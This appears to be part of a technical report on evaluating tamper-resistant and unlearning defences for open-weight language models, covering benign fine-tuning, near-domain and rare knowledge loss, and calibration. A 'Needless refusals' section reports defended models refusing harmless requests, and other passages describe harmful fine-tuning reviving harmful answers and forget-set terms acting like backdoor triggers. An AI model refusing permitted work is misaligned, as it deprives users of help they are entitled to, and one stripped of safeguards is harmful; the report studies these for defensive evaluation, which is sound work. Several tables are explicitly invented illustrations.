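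The evaluator should first test candidate tasks on the undefended model and keep those where training raises the score a lot but leaves it well short of the maximum. SST2 fails this check because trained models score too close to the maximum for the task to show much about differences in learning. When Nguyen and colleagues compared five training methods on Llama-2-7B, all five scored between 91.7 and 93.2 on SST2, while their GSM8K scores ranged from 9.2 to 16.3.

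At least one task should be close to the suppressed domain. For a model that suppresses biosecurity knowledge, this could be answering questions about plant physiology or sorting abstracts in ordinary cell biology. A distant task, such as mathematics, is useful for comparison. If the defended model learns slowly only on biology, shared directions are a likely cause. If it learns equally slowly on every task, the defence has probably damaged learning in general. The evaluator should screen the biology data for material from the forget set, since the developer intended the model to learn that material slowly.

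### Search for settings separately for each model

Fine-tuning recipes come from experience with undefended models, and the best learning rate for a defended model may be quite different. In the extreme case, the two-weight model with a multiplier of 0.1 on both inputs looks almost untrainable at the usual learning rate, but a rate 100 times larger removes the problem. A fair test therefore tunes the learning rate separately for each model, with the same number of trials.

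The evaluator tries five learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001, each about three times the last, and picks the one that scores best on a validation set. If that rate is the lowest or highest tried, the evaluator extends the range. The final scores should come from separate test questions, because the best of five noisy validation results usually overstates performance slightly.

The defended model's score is worth reporting at two learning rates. Its score at the undefended model's best rate is what a user gets by following the usual recipe, and its score at its own best rate is what a user gets by searching for a better setting. If only the first score is poor, the developer can prevent most of the performance loss by publishing recommended settings.

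The optimiser matters for a similar reason. AdamW, which most people use for language models, scales each weight's movement by the recent size of its gradient. In the two-weight model, this cancels one of the multiplier's two effects. The weight w₂ moves at the normal speed but still has to travel ten times as far, from 20 to 30 instead of from 2 to 3. The delay at a small fixed learning rate is then roughly tenfold, compared with 459-fold under plain gradient descent. The delay can differ between optimisers, so the evaluator should test at least AdamW and gradient descent with momentum, and report the results separately. LoRA and full fine-tuning also need separate runs, because they train different sets of weights.

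### Measure the speed and the ceiling

A single score after a fixed number of steps doesn't distinguish between two kinds of damage. A model may learn slowly but end up just as good, so the user needs more computing time. Or it may stop improving too early, in which case more training won't help. To tell these apart, the evaluator records a learning curve, for example by measuring the score at 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps.

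The speed is the number of steps needed to reach a threshold. A reasonable choice is the point at which the undefended model has made 90% of its total gain:

threshold = start + 0.9 × (best − start).

If the undefended model's score rises from 20% to 60%, the threshold is 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 56%. The ceiling is the highest score the model reaches. In the invented results below, defences A and B do different kinds of harm.

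| Model | Learning rate | Steps to 56% | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Its own best | 200 | 60 |
| Defence A | The undefended model's best | 1,000 | 60 |
| Defence A | Its own best | 250 | 60 |
| Defence B | The undefended model's best | More than 3,000 | 48 |
| Defence B | Its own best | More than 3,000 | 49 |

With defence A, learning takes five times as long under the usual recipe but only 1.25 times as long under a better one. Defence B lowers the highest score the model reaches by 12 points at the usual learning rate, and a better rate recovers only one of those points. Comparing only the scores after 3,000 steps would miss the harm from A entirely. If a run never reaches the threshold, the evaluator should record it as "more than 3,000" steps, because excluding it would make learning under the worst defences look faster than it is.

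A defended model may also start lower than the undefended one, as the TAR models probably did in economics, so some of its training steps go into repairing earlier damage. The user still has to run those steps, so the number of steps to a fixed threshold is the right main measure. To check whether the defended model also learns more slowly, the evaluator can count the steps each model needs to make 90% of its own gain.

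Needing more training steps is a different problem from needing more training examples. A hospital with 300 labelled discharge letters can train on them for more passes, but it can't easily get 3,000. Repeating the test with 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples shows whether extra passes make up for the slower learning or whether the defended model needs more data.

Each result also needs several runs with different random seeds. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one harmful fine-tuning test three times, 16%, 44% and 37% of the RepNoise model's answers were harmful, compared with 27%, 25% and 25% for BECON. Judged by the first run alone, RepNoise would have looked clearly better than BECON, but it did much worse in the other two. These figures measure protection, but benign learning probably varies between runs too.

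### Check the safeguard on the same fine-tuned model

The settings that restore benign learning may also remove the protection. After five epochs of training on harmful data, the BECON model gave harmful answers 1% of the time at a learning rate of 0.00001, 34% at 0.00005 and 48% at 0.0001. If a defended model learns a benign task well only at the highest of these rates, its developer can't claim both that score and the protection measured at the lowest rate.

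The evaluator should test the safeguard on the same checkpoint that produced the benign score, using hazardous questions for suppressed knowledge, as in TAR's economics test, and harmful requests for refusal. The undefended model and the one with plain safety training should get the same check, because benign fine-tuning can weaken their safeguards too. Rerunning a general benchmark on each checkpoint is also worthwhile, in case a model lost other abilities in learning the new task.

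The full programme is expensive, but a smaller version covers the main risks. Training three models on two tasks at five learning rates, all with AdamW and LoRA, takes 30 runs. Repeating the best learning rate for each model and task with two more seeds adds 12, for a total of 42. If that is still too many, the evaluator can drop the distant task and keep the near-domain one, where the theory predicts the largest delay and developers have published the least evidence.

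## Test nearby knowledge, rare knowledge and unfamiliar inputs

A tamper-resistant model can lose harmless knowledge related to the suppressed domain before anyone fine-tunes it. A defence is most likely to damage this knowledge, because it shares vocabulary, concepts and probably weights with the suppressed material. TAR's reported capability score doesn't measure this loss.

### The subjects missing from TAR's score

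Tamirisa and colleagues don't list the MMLU subjects they excluded for each suppressed domain or give scores for them. The undefended model scores 67.3 on the remaining questions for biosecurity and 68.2 for each of the other two domains. The biosecurity exclusions must therefore differ from the others, but readers can infer little else about the exclusions from the published scores.

Unnoticed damage is most likely in subjects that the WMDP benchmark treats as knowledge worth keeping. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that WMDP takes its retain questions from MMLU's college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, would therefore count a drop in virology accuracy as damage, but TAR's score probably wouldn't show it.

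Overall MMLU scores can't show how much accuracy TAR lost on the excluded subjects. If those subjects contain 600 of the 14,079 questions, and TAR lowered accuracy by 40 points more there than elsewhere, the full score would fall by only 1.7 points more than the score without them. Qi and colleagues tested TAR on full MMLU, but their test conditions differ too much from those of Tamirisa and colleagues for such a small difference to be informative. An evaluator can measure the loss directly by running the released TAR model and the undefended model on all 57 subjects and publishing both models' scores on each subject.

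### Grade the questions by distance from the forget set

A low score in virology is hard to interpret on its own, because the defence may have damaged virology or damaged everything. A graded test uses several groups of questions at increasing distances from the forget set. For a model that suppresses biosecurity knowledge, the groups could be:

- the suppressed knowledge itself, tested with WMDP's biology questions
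- closely related harmless knowledge, such as how vaccines work or how a virus enters a cell
- the rest of the field, such as ecology and plant physiology
- unrelated subjects, such as contract law

The evaluator then plots the share of above-chance accuracy that the defended model kept in each group. Li and colleagues' results for the model Zephyr-7B, which Thaker and colleagues reprint, are enough for a rough curve. They cover two unlearning methods, RMU and SSD. SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set. The last two columns correct for the 25% accuracy expected from guessing.

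| Test | Undefended | RMU | SSD | Share kept, RMU | Share kept, SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7 | 31.2 | 50.2 | 16% | 65% |
| Virology (MMLU) | 52.4 | 25.9 | 38.0 | 3% | 47% |
| College biology (MMLU) | 68.1 | 63.2 | 46.5 | 89% | 50% |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 40.7 | 97% | 47% |

RMU's curve drops sharply at virology. The model lost only one point on MMLU as a whole, but in virology it scored at about the level of random guessing, no better than on the hazardous questions. Its fall in college biology could be due to chance, since that subject has only 144 questions. SSD did more general damage, and its curve is nearly flat at about half of the original ability on all three MMLU rows. Someone who compared only the MMLU scores would prefer RMU by 16 points, even though SSD scored higher in virology.

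Neither method resists tampering, so the table shows how to read such a curve but doesn't show what TAR's would look like. If TAR's curve drops sharply, the drop may come further from the target topic, because TAR's forget data include ordinary cell biology.

A low WMDP score doesn't have to come with a sharp drop in virology accuracy. Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise WMDP questions so that a filter could block them without changing the model. Accuracy on held-out hazardous biology questions fell to 31.7%, about the same as with RMU, while virology stayed at 49.4%. But they trained the classifier on questions from the same two benchmarks, so it may have learned to tell the benchmarks apart more than the subjects. A filter also doesn't protect an open-weight model, since anyone can remove the filter.

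The evaluator should assign questions to groups before seeing any results. One way is to group them by their similarity to the nearest passage in the forget set and have a biologist check a sample. The undefended model also needs to have similar accuracy on each group. Otherwise, a larger drop in accuracy on the questions closest to the forget set might only mean those questions were harder to begin with.

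LAB-Bench, the biology test in Hossain and colleagues' suite, tests practical research skills that exam questions don't, such as working with DNA sequences and laboratory protocols. But small models may score too low on it to show a loss. If an undefended model scores 30% where guessing gives 25%, the most it can lose is 5 points. With 200 questions and 20% of answers flipping between right and wrong, the paired margin of error is 6.2 points, so even a total loss could be indistinguishable from noise. An evaluator should check that the undefended model scores well above chance on each LAB-Bench task before using it.

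### Ask open questions about the forget set's keywords

Exam subjects are a coarse measure of distance. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) built a finer one in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They took keywords from the forget data, had a language model write harmless questions about each keyword, and removed questions that were invalid or that the forget data could help answer. A language model then rated the original and unlearned models' answers from 1 to 10.

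Ko and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with biology forget data. They tested the other three methods, NPOGD, LLMU and GAKL, on Mistral-7B-Instruct with forget data on subjects like drugs and weapons. These three all use gradients to train the model away from the forget data.

| Method | MMLU | MT-Bench | Answers to keyword questions | Answers with the lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.3 → 7.0 | 7.8 → 4.5 | 46% |
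| NPOGD | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 32% |
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 7.3 → 3.5 | 39% |
| GAKL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75% |

The lowest mark on these questions usually meant that an answer was incomplete or gibberish. The original models' answers never got that mark, but nearly half did after RMU. In one example, the model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

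MMLU missed most of this, but MT-Bench scores did fall for the three gradient methods. RMU's score fell by only 0.3 on MT-Bench but by 3.4 on the keyword questions. Both tests require written answers, so a general inability to write would have lowered both scores sharply. Most of the fall on the keyword questions must therefore come from their closeness to the forget set.

A fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, was misleading. Its scores rose with the three gradient methods, probably because its 817 questions had served as the retain set. A benchmark that overlaps with the retain data measures whether training succeeded on those questions, so evaluators should check for overlap before using a benchmark to measure what the model kept.

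In the same study, Ko and colleagues trained another language model to search for prompts on which the unlearned model failed, and kept only the worst cases. The RMU model got the lowest mark on 74 of these 75 prompts (98.7%). The failures are real, because the original model's answers to the same prompts averaged 7.7. But the search selected prompts for failure, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often a user would encounter such failures. For RMU, the prompts also stayed close in meaning to the keyword questions, although the search was free to go further. The 46% figure is a much better guide to ordinary use near the suppressed subject, because it comes from questions written without reference to the unlearned model's answers.

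Keyword filtering can remove harmless questions. For RMU, it cut 1,000 questions to 105, probably because the forget data came from biology papers that contain a lot of harmless text. The same filter applied to TAR would remove many questions on cell division, and damage to that knowledge would then count as intended, even though it is ordinary biology. It makes sense to score the removed questions separately and have a biologist mark the ones that carry no risk.

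An evaluator needs near-domain questions that the developer has never seen, because developers may add the questions a model failed to the retain set. When Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on its failed questions, its average on the keyword questions rose from 3.5 to more than 7, but harmful answers returned. Their classifier flagged 10% or 90% of the answers to the harmful prompts, depending on the training loss. They also repeated the unlearning with a retain set that included 100 of the keyword questions. The average on all 161 keyword questions was 6.1 after the first round, 2.4 after the second and 4.7 after the third. Even the highest of these averages is inflated, because most of the test questions had been in the training data. New searches also kept finding new failures.

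All of this evidence concerns unlearning. TAR also starts by suppressing knowledge, so it could plausibly cause similar losses, but Ko and colleagues didn't test it. Such a test could use the public *LLM GAT* collection, which contains versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with eight methods, including TAR, that are meant to remove dual-use biology knowledge.

### Put a forget-set term into a harmless question

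Some harmless questions mention a word from the suppressed subject but are otherwise unrelated to it. A historian might refer to the coronavirus when asking about the economy of 2020, for example. Thaker and colleagues tested the effect of such mentions by replacing one random wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in RMU's forget data. This change should make no difference. They dropped questions with "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been right.

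The undefended model's accuracy mostly rose, presumably because such an odd option is easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology. These are probably percentage points, since its final accuracy was close to chance.

They ran the same test on a model that combined RMU with latent adversarial training. It scored below chance (about 25%) in every subject group they tested, so it must have favoured wrong answers. It may have been choosing the inserted term itself, which anyone with the individual answers could check.

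This is the most relevant result here for tamper resistance, because latent adversarial training prepares a model for attackers who change its activations. It fits the earlier prediction that such training extends the safeguard to harmless inputs near the harmful ones. But it is only one comparison on one model, and the other results in this group are about suppressing knowledge rather than tamper resistance.

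Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. RMU trains the model to move its activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector. Retain text seldom contains forget-set terms, so the model can meet both parts of the objective by changing its activations only when those terms appear. The terms then work like the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain word appears. Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning methods based on preference training have the same weakness.

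They model the term's effect as random noise with variance η in the activations. If J describes how strongly the output responds to the activations, the change in the output follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

η · JᵀJ.

In one dimension, the standard deviation of the noise is √η times the sensitivity. If η is 0.04 and the gap between the scores of the right answer and the runner-up has a sensitivity of 3, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The answer then flips about 20% of the time if the gap was 0.5, and less than 0.1% of the time if the gap was 2. The model should therefore fail first on the questions it was least sure about.

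The formula assumes small noise centred on zero. A fall to near chance looks like the result of a larger disturbance, and a true backdoor would push the activations in a particular direction. So the formula is probably better at predicting which answers are fragile than how many will fail.

Dang and colleagues also propose a remedy: adding a little random noise to the activations on retain text during unlearning. They report that this makes models much less sensitive to forget-set terms without weakening the suppression or the retained abilities. TAR may well have the same weakness, because its first stage, Random Mapping, also ties the tokens of forget text to fixed random vectors. Whether the noise would help TAR is unknown.

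To test a defended model for this effect, an evaluator also needs to insert a control term that is equally out of place but unrelated to the forget set. Thaker and colleagues don't report such a control. "Treaty of Utrecht" would work for most science questions. The scores below are invented.

| Version of the questions | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 61 |
| One wrong option replaced by an unrelated term | 68 | 64 |
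| One wrong option replaced by a forget-set term | 68 | 45 |

The defended model scores 19 points lower with the forget-set term than with the unrelated one, and the undefended model scores the same with both, so the forget-set term causes the drop. This loss is on top of the 4 points the defended model had lost on the original questions. Without the middle row, the evaluator couldn't rule out that any strange option lowers the defended model's score.

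Requests that mix forgotten and retained topics are a variant of the same problem. Thaker and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and paired a question about an author the model was meant to forget with one about an author it should still know. A model that had never seen the first author's data made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model unlearned by preference training tended to refuse the whole prompt, although it did well on the second question alone. The pairing hardly affected gradient ascent, a cruder method with lower scores overall. An evaluator can test any safeguard this way by pairing a hazardous question with an unrelated harmless one and grading only the answer to the harmless one.

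### Sort questions by how rare the fact is

Tamper-resistant training could damage rare knowledge in any subject, even one far from the forget set, because the retain set omits most rare facts. A model is also usually less sure of rare facts, so a disturbance that leaves common facts intact could change its answer about a rare one, as in the calculation with gaps of 0.5 and 2.

Testing rare knowledge requires a way to measure how rare a fact is. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues count the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of which enzyme is deficient in Tay-Sachs disease, they would count documents that mention both Tay-Sachs and hexosaminidase A. The count is only a proxy, because a document can mention both without stating the fact, but they found that models answer far more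 accurately when the count is high.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker and colleagues removed a large share of the weights from image classifiers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the networks did much worse on a small set of images, many of them unusual. This is a reason to run the test on defended language models, but not a basis for predicting the result. Compression removes weights without regard to their subject, while a defence adds training aimed at one subject and uses a retain set to protect the rest.

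Tamirisa and colleagues don't report accuracy by frequency, and it isn't clear that anyone has measured it for a tamper-resistant model. The following experiment would do so.

1. Write 1,000 four-option questions for each of three levels of frequency, half of them on biology and half on unrelated subjects.
2. Count the documents for each fact in a large public text collection. Meta hasn't published Llama-3's training data, so for a Llama-3 model this is an approximation. A model with public training data, such as Pythia, allows an exact count.
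3. Count the passages in the defence's retain set that mention the fact.
4. Score the undefended model, the defended model, and a model with the same knowledge suppressed but no tamper resistance. Compare the probabilities they give to the four complete answers, so that a model that can no longer write fluently doesn't fail for that reason alone.
5. Compare the share of above-chance accuracy kept at each level.

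The fourth step matters because Che and colleagues' TAR model could hardly write. It would have failed any test requiring free-form answers on common and rare facts alike, which would have hidden any difference between the two.

These invented results show what a long-tail loss would look like. The second column gives the share of a typical benchmark's questions at each level.

| Documents that mention the fact | Share of benchmark | Undefended | Defended | Above-chance accuracy kept |
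|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 90% | 85 | 82 | 95% |
| 100 to 10,000 | 9% | 65 | 55 | 75% |
| Fewer than 100 | 1% | 45 | 30 | 25% |

The benchmark average would fall by less than 4 points, even though the model had lost three quarters of its above-chance accuracy on rare facts. With 1,000 questions per level and 20% of answers switching between right and wrong, the margin of error for the paired comparison is 2.8 points, so the 15-point fall in the last row would be easy to detect.

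Splitting the results further, by field and by how often each fact appears in the retain set, would help to find the cause. If accuracy on rare facts falls in biology but not in law, the suppression is probably spreading within its own field. If it falls equally in both, the training has done more general damage. Now suppose two facts are equally rare in the original training data, but only one appears in the retain set. If the model loses only the other one, a broader retain set can reduce the loss. If it loses both, more data of that kind may not help.

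Testing only the questions that the undefended model gets right exaggerates the capability loss, because some of those answers were lucky and the undefended model would miss a few if the questions were reworded. An evaluator can correct for this by selecting the questions with one wording, testing both models with another, and counting only the defended model's additional mistakes.

### Other languages, formats and tools

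The TAR retain set consists of instruction data and passages from the Pile, a mostly English text collection. Nothing in the objective directly protects the model's Turkish or Hindi. None of the capability tests in Hossain and colleagues' toolkit is devoted to other languages either. The toolkit's multilingual part is an attack that uses fine-tuning in other languages to remove a safeguard.

A language test needs the same questions in each language. Then, if the defence lowers accuracy by 3 points in English and by 12 in Turkish, the extra 9 points can't come from harder subject matter. Translation errors lower the scores of both the defended and undefended models, so they matter less than in an ordinary comparison between languages. The undefended model must score well above chance in every language tested, because otherwise a small drop could just mean that its score had little room to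 fall.

Changing the format of a test takes less work than translating it, and can reveal that a method depends on the test's wording. Thaker and colleagues found an extreme case in ECO, an unlearning method that uses a classifier to decide which prompts to disrupt. The evaluation software began each question with a line naming its topic. The names of harmless topics often included the word "college" and those of hazardous topics didn't, and the classifier had learned to rely on this difference. Once they removed the line, it sorted only 37% of the questions correctly, which is worse than chance. ECO changes prompts rather than weights, so it isn't a defence for open-weight models, but a model's weights could also come to depend on such a cue if the retain data resemble benchmark questions. Running the test with and without the topic line checks for this with almost no extra work.

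Like long answers, tasks with many steps can turn a small loss into a large one. Suppose a task takes 20 tool calls, such as searching a database or running a program, and any mistake ruins the result. If the defence lowers the model's success rate per call from 98% to 95%, the model will complete 36% of such tasks instead of 67%. A benchmark of single questions would show a loss of only 3 percentage points.

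Tool use also exposes a model to text that nobody chose for it. A model with suppressed cybersecurity knowledge may have to read server logs full of words like "exploit" while looking for an ordinary fault. If forget-set terms act as triggers, it could fail partway through a harmless job. This failure is a prediction from the unlearning studies, which used questions, not tools. To test it, an evaluator can give the defended and undefended models the same tasks twice, once with a forget-set term in a tool's output and once with a neutral term in the same place.

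### Needless refusals

When a safeguard works by refusal, the nearby cases to test are harmless requests that look dangerous. Two public tests cover these. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones. It includes the unsafe prompts because a model could avoid all needless refusals by never refusing anything. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't.

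Direct evidence on excessive refusal in defended models is mixed. As described earlier, circuit breakers nearly tripled the refusal rate on WildChat requests, and the T-Vaccine model refused too many exam questions. Rosati and colleagues tested the RepNoise defence for exaggerated refusals and found that it generally neither improved nor worsened the model's behaviour on such safety tests.

They also tested the RepNoise model on subjects related to harmful text. Its score rose from 0.59 to 0.60 on a test of moral judgment and fell from 0.64 to 0.63 on CrowS-Pairs, which measures social stereotypes. It lost at most 0.02 on each of five standard benchmarks, including MMLU. These results are good evidence that RepNoise didn't broadly damage Llama-2-7B-chat, but weaker evidence about its ability on related subjects, because CrowS-Pairs measures which of two sentences a model assigns a higher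 probability, not what it knows or can do.

Counting refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't help" would mistake incoherent replies for helpful answers. A model with circuit breakers may begin a proper answer and then break off into gibberish, and the RMU model's failures on harmless biology questions were often of this kind. A grader, human or automatic, should sort each reply from both models into one of four groups: useful answer, wrong answer, refusal, or incoherent text. Refusals and incoherent text are equally useless to the person who asked, but they need different fixes. Adding harmless requests to the retain set may reduce refusals, while incoherent text suggests that the defence is disrupting the model's activations on inputs it should leave alone.

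## Test whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy

A defended model can answer as many questions correctly as the undefended one and still be less useful if its confidence no longer shows which answers need checking. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to its answer, or the figure it gives when someone asks how sure it is. Tamper-resistant training could plausibly distort both, but nobody seems to have published calibration results for TAR, RepNoise or circuit breakers.

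### Why accuracy can't detect a change in confidence

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and then converts the logits into probabilities. MMLU grading takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest logit as the model's answer, as *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) describes. How far that logit is ahead of the others doesn't affect the score.

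The formula for the conversion is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the logit of option i and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the right option has a logit of 3 and the other three have logits of 1. The right option then gets a probability of 71% at T = 1, 39% at T = 3 and more than 99% at T = 0.3. The model is right each time. A change in T alters the confidence of every answer in the test and leaves the MMLU score exactly where it was. The same is true of any other change that keeps the top option on top.

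### Four measures of confidence

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers n_m out of N:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in the chosen answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Log loss is the average over all answers of −log c if the answer is right and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong. Lower is better for ECE, the Brier score and log loss.

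AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance.

The three hypothetical models below each answer 65% of questions correctly. Model C is 90% confident in half of its answers and 40% confident in the other half, and its accuracy in each half matches its confidence.

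| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 65% confident | 65% | 0 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| B, always 90% confident | 65% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| C, 90% or 40% confident | 65% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

For model B, the squared error is 0.01 on a right answer and 0.81 on a wrong one, so the Brier score is 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81 = 0.29. Models A and C both have a perfect ECE, but only C's confidence helps identify its mistakes.

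Suppose a user asks each model 1,000 questions and acts on any answer with a confidence above 80% without checking it. With model A, the user has to check every answer. With model B, the user acts on all 1,000 answers, and 350 are wrong instead of the 100 expected from the model's 90% confidence. With model C, the user acts on 500 answers, of which 50 are wrong. MMLU would give all three models the same score.

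An evaluator can report the share of answers that are wrong but given with confidence above the user's threshold. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports this share for generated programs, and uses the term "False Trust" for insecure code that the model rated at least 80% likely to be secure.

Several measures are worth reporting because they can disagree. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares models that flag unsafe text. Llama-Guard 4 had a better ECE than ShieldGemma 2B (0.13 against 0.20) and a better Brier score (0.13 against 0.18), but a much worse log loss (1.69 against 0.64). A few extremely confident mistakes could explain the worse log loss. A wrong answer with 99.99% confidence adds 9.2 to the log loss total, but no answer can add more than 1 to the Brier total.

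### How a defence could distort confidence

TAR's entropy term could make the model less sure about harmless cell biology. Suppose its probabilities there become a mixture of the old ones and an even split between the four options:

new p = (1 − m) × old p + m / 4.

With m = 0.6, an option's probability falls from 90% to 51%. The mixture keeps the options in the same order for any m below 1, so accuracy doesn't change. But if the model is right on 90% of the questions where its top option started at 90%, its ECE on them rises from 0 to 0.39.

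The entropy loss covers Llama-3's whole vocabulary, though, so the uncertainty may spread far beyond the four letters. If it does, m = 0.6 lowers the right letter's probability from 90% to 36% and the four letters' total from 100% to 40%. An evaluator who rescales the four letters to add up to 100% would get 90% for the right one again and miss the change, so their total probability before rescaling is worth recording too. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) makes a related check, comparing the logits of the four options with those of the tokens the model would generate. NPO, one of the methods it tests, did well on multiple-choice questions but much worse on open ones.

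RepNoise and circuit breakers could cause confident errors instead. They scramble or redirect the model's activations on harmful text, and neither training objective controls the confidence of the resulting output. If a harmless question triggers the same change, the model could answer with high or low confidence.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that if RMU brings the activations of every forget token close to the method's fixed vector, the logits centre on values that don't depend on the question. The model's confidence would then have little to do with whether its answer is right, so AUROC should be close to 0.5.

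They predict that the model will have low confidence after RMU, and they support this by showing that the largest logit at each generated token was generally lower on 3,260 hazardous questions. But a lower logit doesn't necessarily mean a lower probability, because subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two options, logits of 20 and 18 give the top option a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The test also didn't include harmless questions.

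Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found that the direction of the change depends on the method. On hazardous biology questions, methods based on gradient ascent, which raise the loss on forget data, made the model extremely confident in its first token, often a rare or irrelevant one. With RMU, the model invented answers but didn't concentrate probability this way. RepNoise's objective also includes an ascent term, so it is reasonable to check for overconfidence near the forget set there too.

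### What related measurements suggest

None of the capability tests that Hossain and colleagues list for TamperBench is designed to measure calibration. Newer work on resisting relearning also tends to check accuracy. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), for example, checks general capability with MMLU accuracy. Its subtitle includes "Margin Calibration", but this refers to the margins used in its training method.

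*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes maximising the entropy of each next token so that an unlearned model is less likely to hallucinate. The nearest evidence of how such a method affects retained questions comes from two consistency tests that Gu and colleagues ran on ME+GD, a method of this type. When asked to judge its own answers to common-sense questions, the unlearned model agreed with 91.5% of them, compared with 87.9% for the original model. When misleading examples preceded reasoning questions, it resisted them and answered correctly 46.8% of the time, down from 53.4%.

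Neither test measures calibration, since a model can agree with its own wrong answers. But the drop in the second test suggests that entropy-based methods can affect how firmly a model sticks to its answers outside the forget set.

A result from a simpler kind of model suggests the opposite. *Delete and Retain* (2025) removed one category from a document classifier. The classifier then confidently assigned documents from that category to other categories, but its confidence on the remaining categories did not measurably change. However, a classifier's categories are separate, while ordinary biology overlaps with hazardous biology, so the damage may spread further in a language model.

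Ordinary post-training, the instruction and preference training that turns a base model into an assistant, can change calibration a lot. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.017 to 0.264, and the number of wrong answers with at least 95% confidence rose from 56 to 560. Accuracy also fell, from 57.7% to 47.6%, so an accuracy test would also have revealed a problem.

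Several of the paper's figures conflict. For example, it puts the increase in confident errors under plain prompts at 4.1 to 6.0 times in one place and 4.1 to 13.7 times in another. The finding that confident errors increase is more credible than the exact size of the increase. It is also consistent with *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which argues that instruction tuning and training on human preferences hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

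These studies don't show that tamper resistance has the same effect, but they affect the choice of baseline. TAR's starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has already had ordinary post-training and is probably overconfident, so a defence that lowers its confidence could reduce its ECE. *Navigating Noise* (2023) reports that adding noise during training can improve calibration in this way.

Suppose the undefended model is always 80% confident, the defended model is always 60% confident, and both are right 65% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.15 to 0.05, but a user who acts only on answers with confidence above 70% can no longer use any of the model's answers. The evaluator should therefore also report the signed gap (average confidence minus accuracy), which here goes from +15 percentage points to −5.

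### Record probabilities and stated confidence

The evaluator asks both models the same questions, grouped by distance from the forget set, and reports the results for each group separately. With TAR, the signed gap should fall most in the closest group.

For a multiple-choice answer, the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter. For a written answer, Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.69. In a long answer, the mean can stay high even when one token, such as a wrong number, has a very low probability. *UtilityBench* (2026) therefore adds a second score based only on the least likely 10% of the tokens.

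*UtilityBench* also requires the model to end its reply with the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer is correct. If the model refuses, it must still give this number for the answer it would have given. This is useful for defended models because leaving out refused questions would mean comparing models on different sets of questions. Some defended models also have trouble following answer formats, so the evaluator should count the replies that lack a number. Many replies will give the same round number, such as 90, so AUROC has to treat ties consistently.

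The prompts also have to match, because their format can change the results. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors with its chat template and 864 without it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models also become more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own output rather than the user's.

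A model can appear honest about its uncertainty because of the test's format. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, E, and models trained with gradient ascent often chose it, but they also often chose E when it was an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. When the options appeared in random order, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. A test that lets the model answer "I don't know" needs a control that puts an irrelevant sentence in its place.

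### Refit the temperature

If a defence has only made all the model's answers too confident or not confident enough, a single temperature correction could be enough to fix them. To test this, the evaluator takes the defended and undefended models separately, finds the temperature that gives each the lowest log loss on half of the questions, and then measures its ECE on the other half. A fitted temperature above 1 means the model was overconfident, and one below 1 means it was underconfident.

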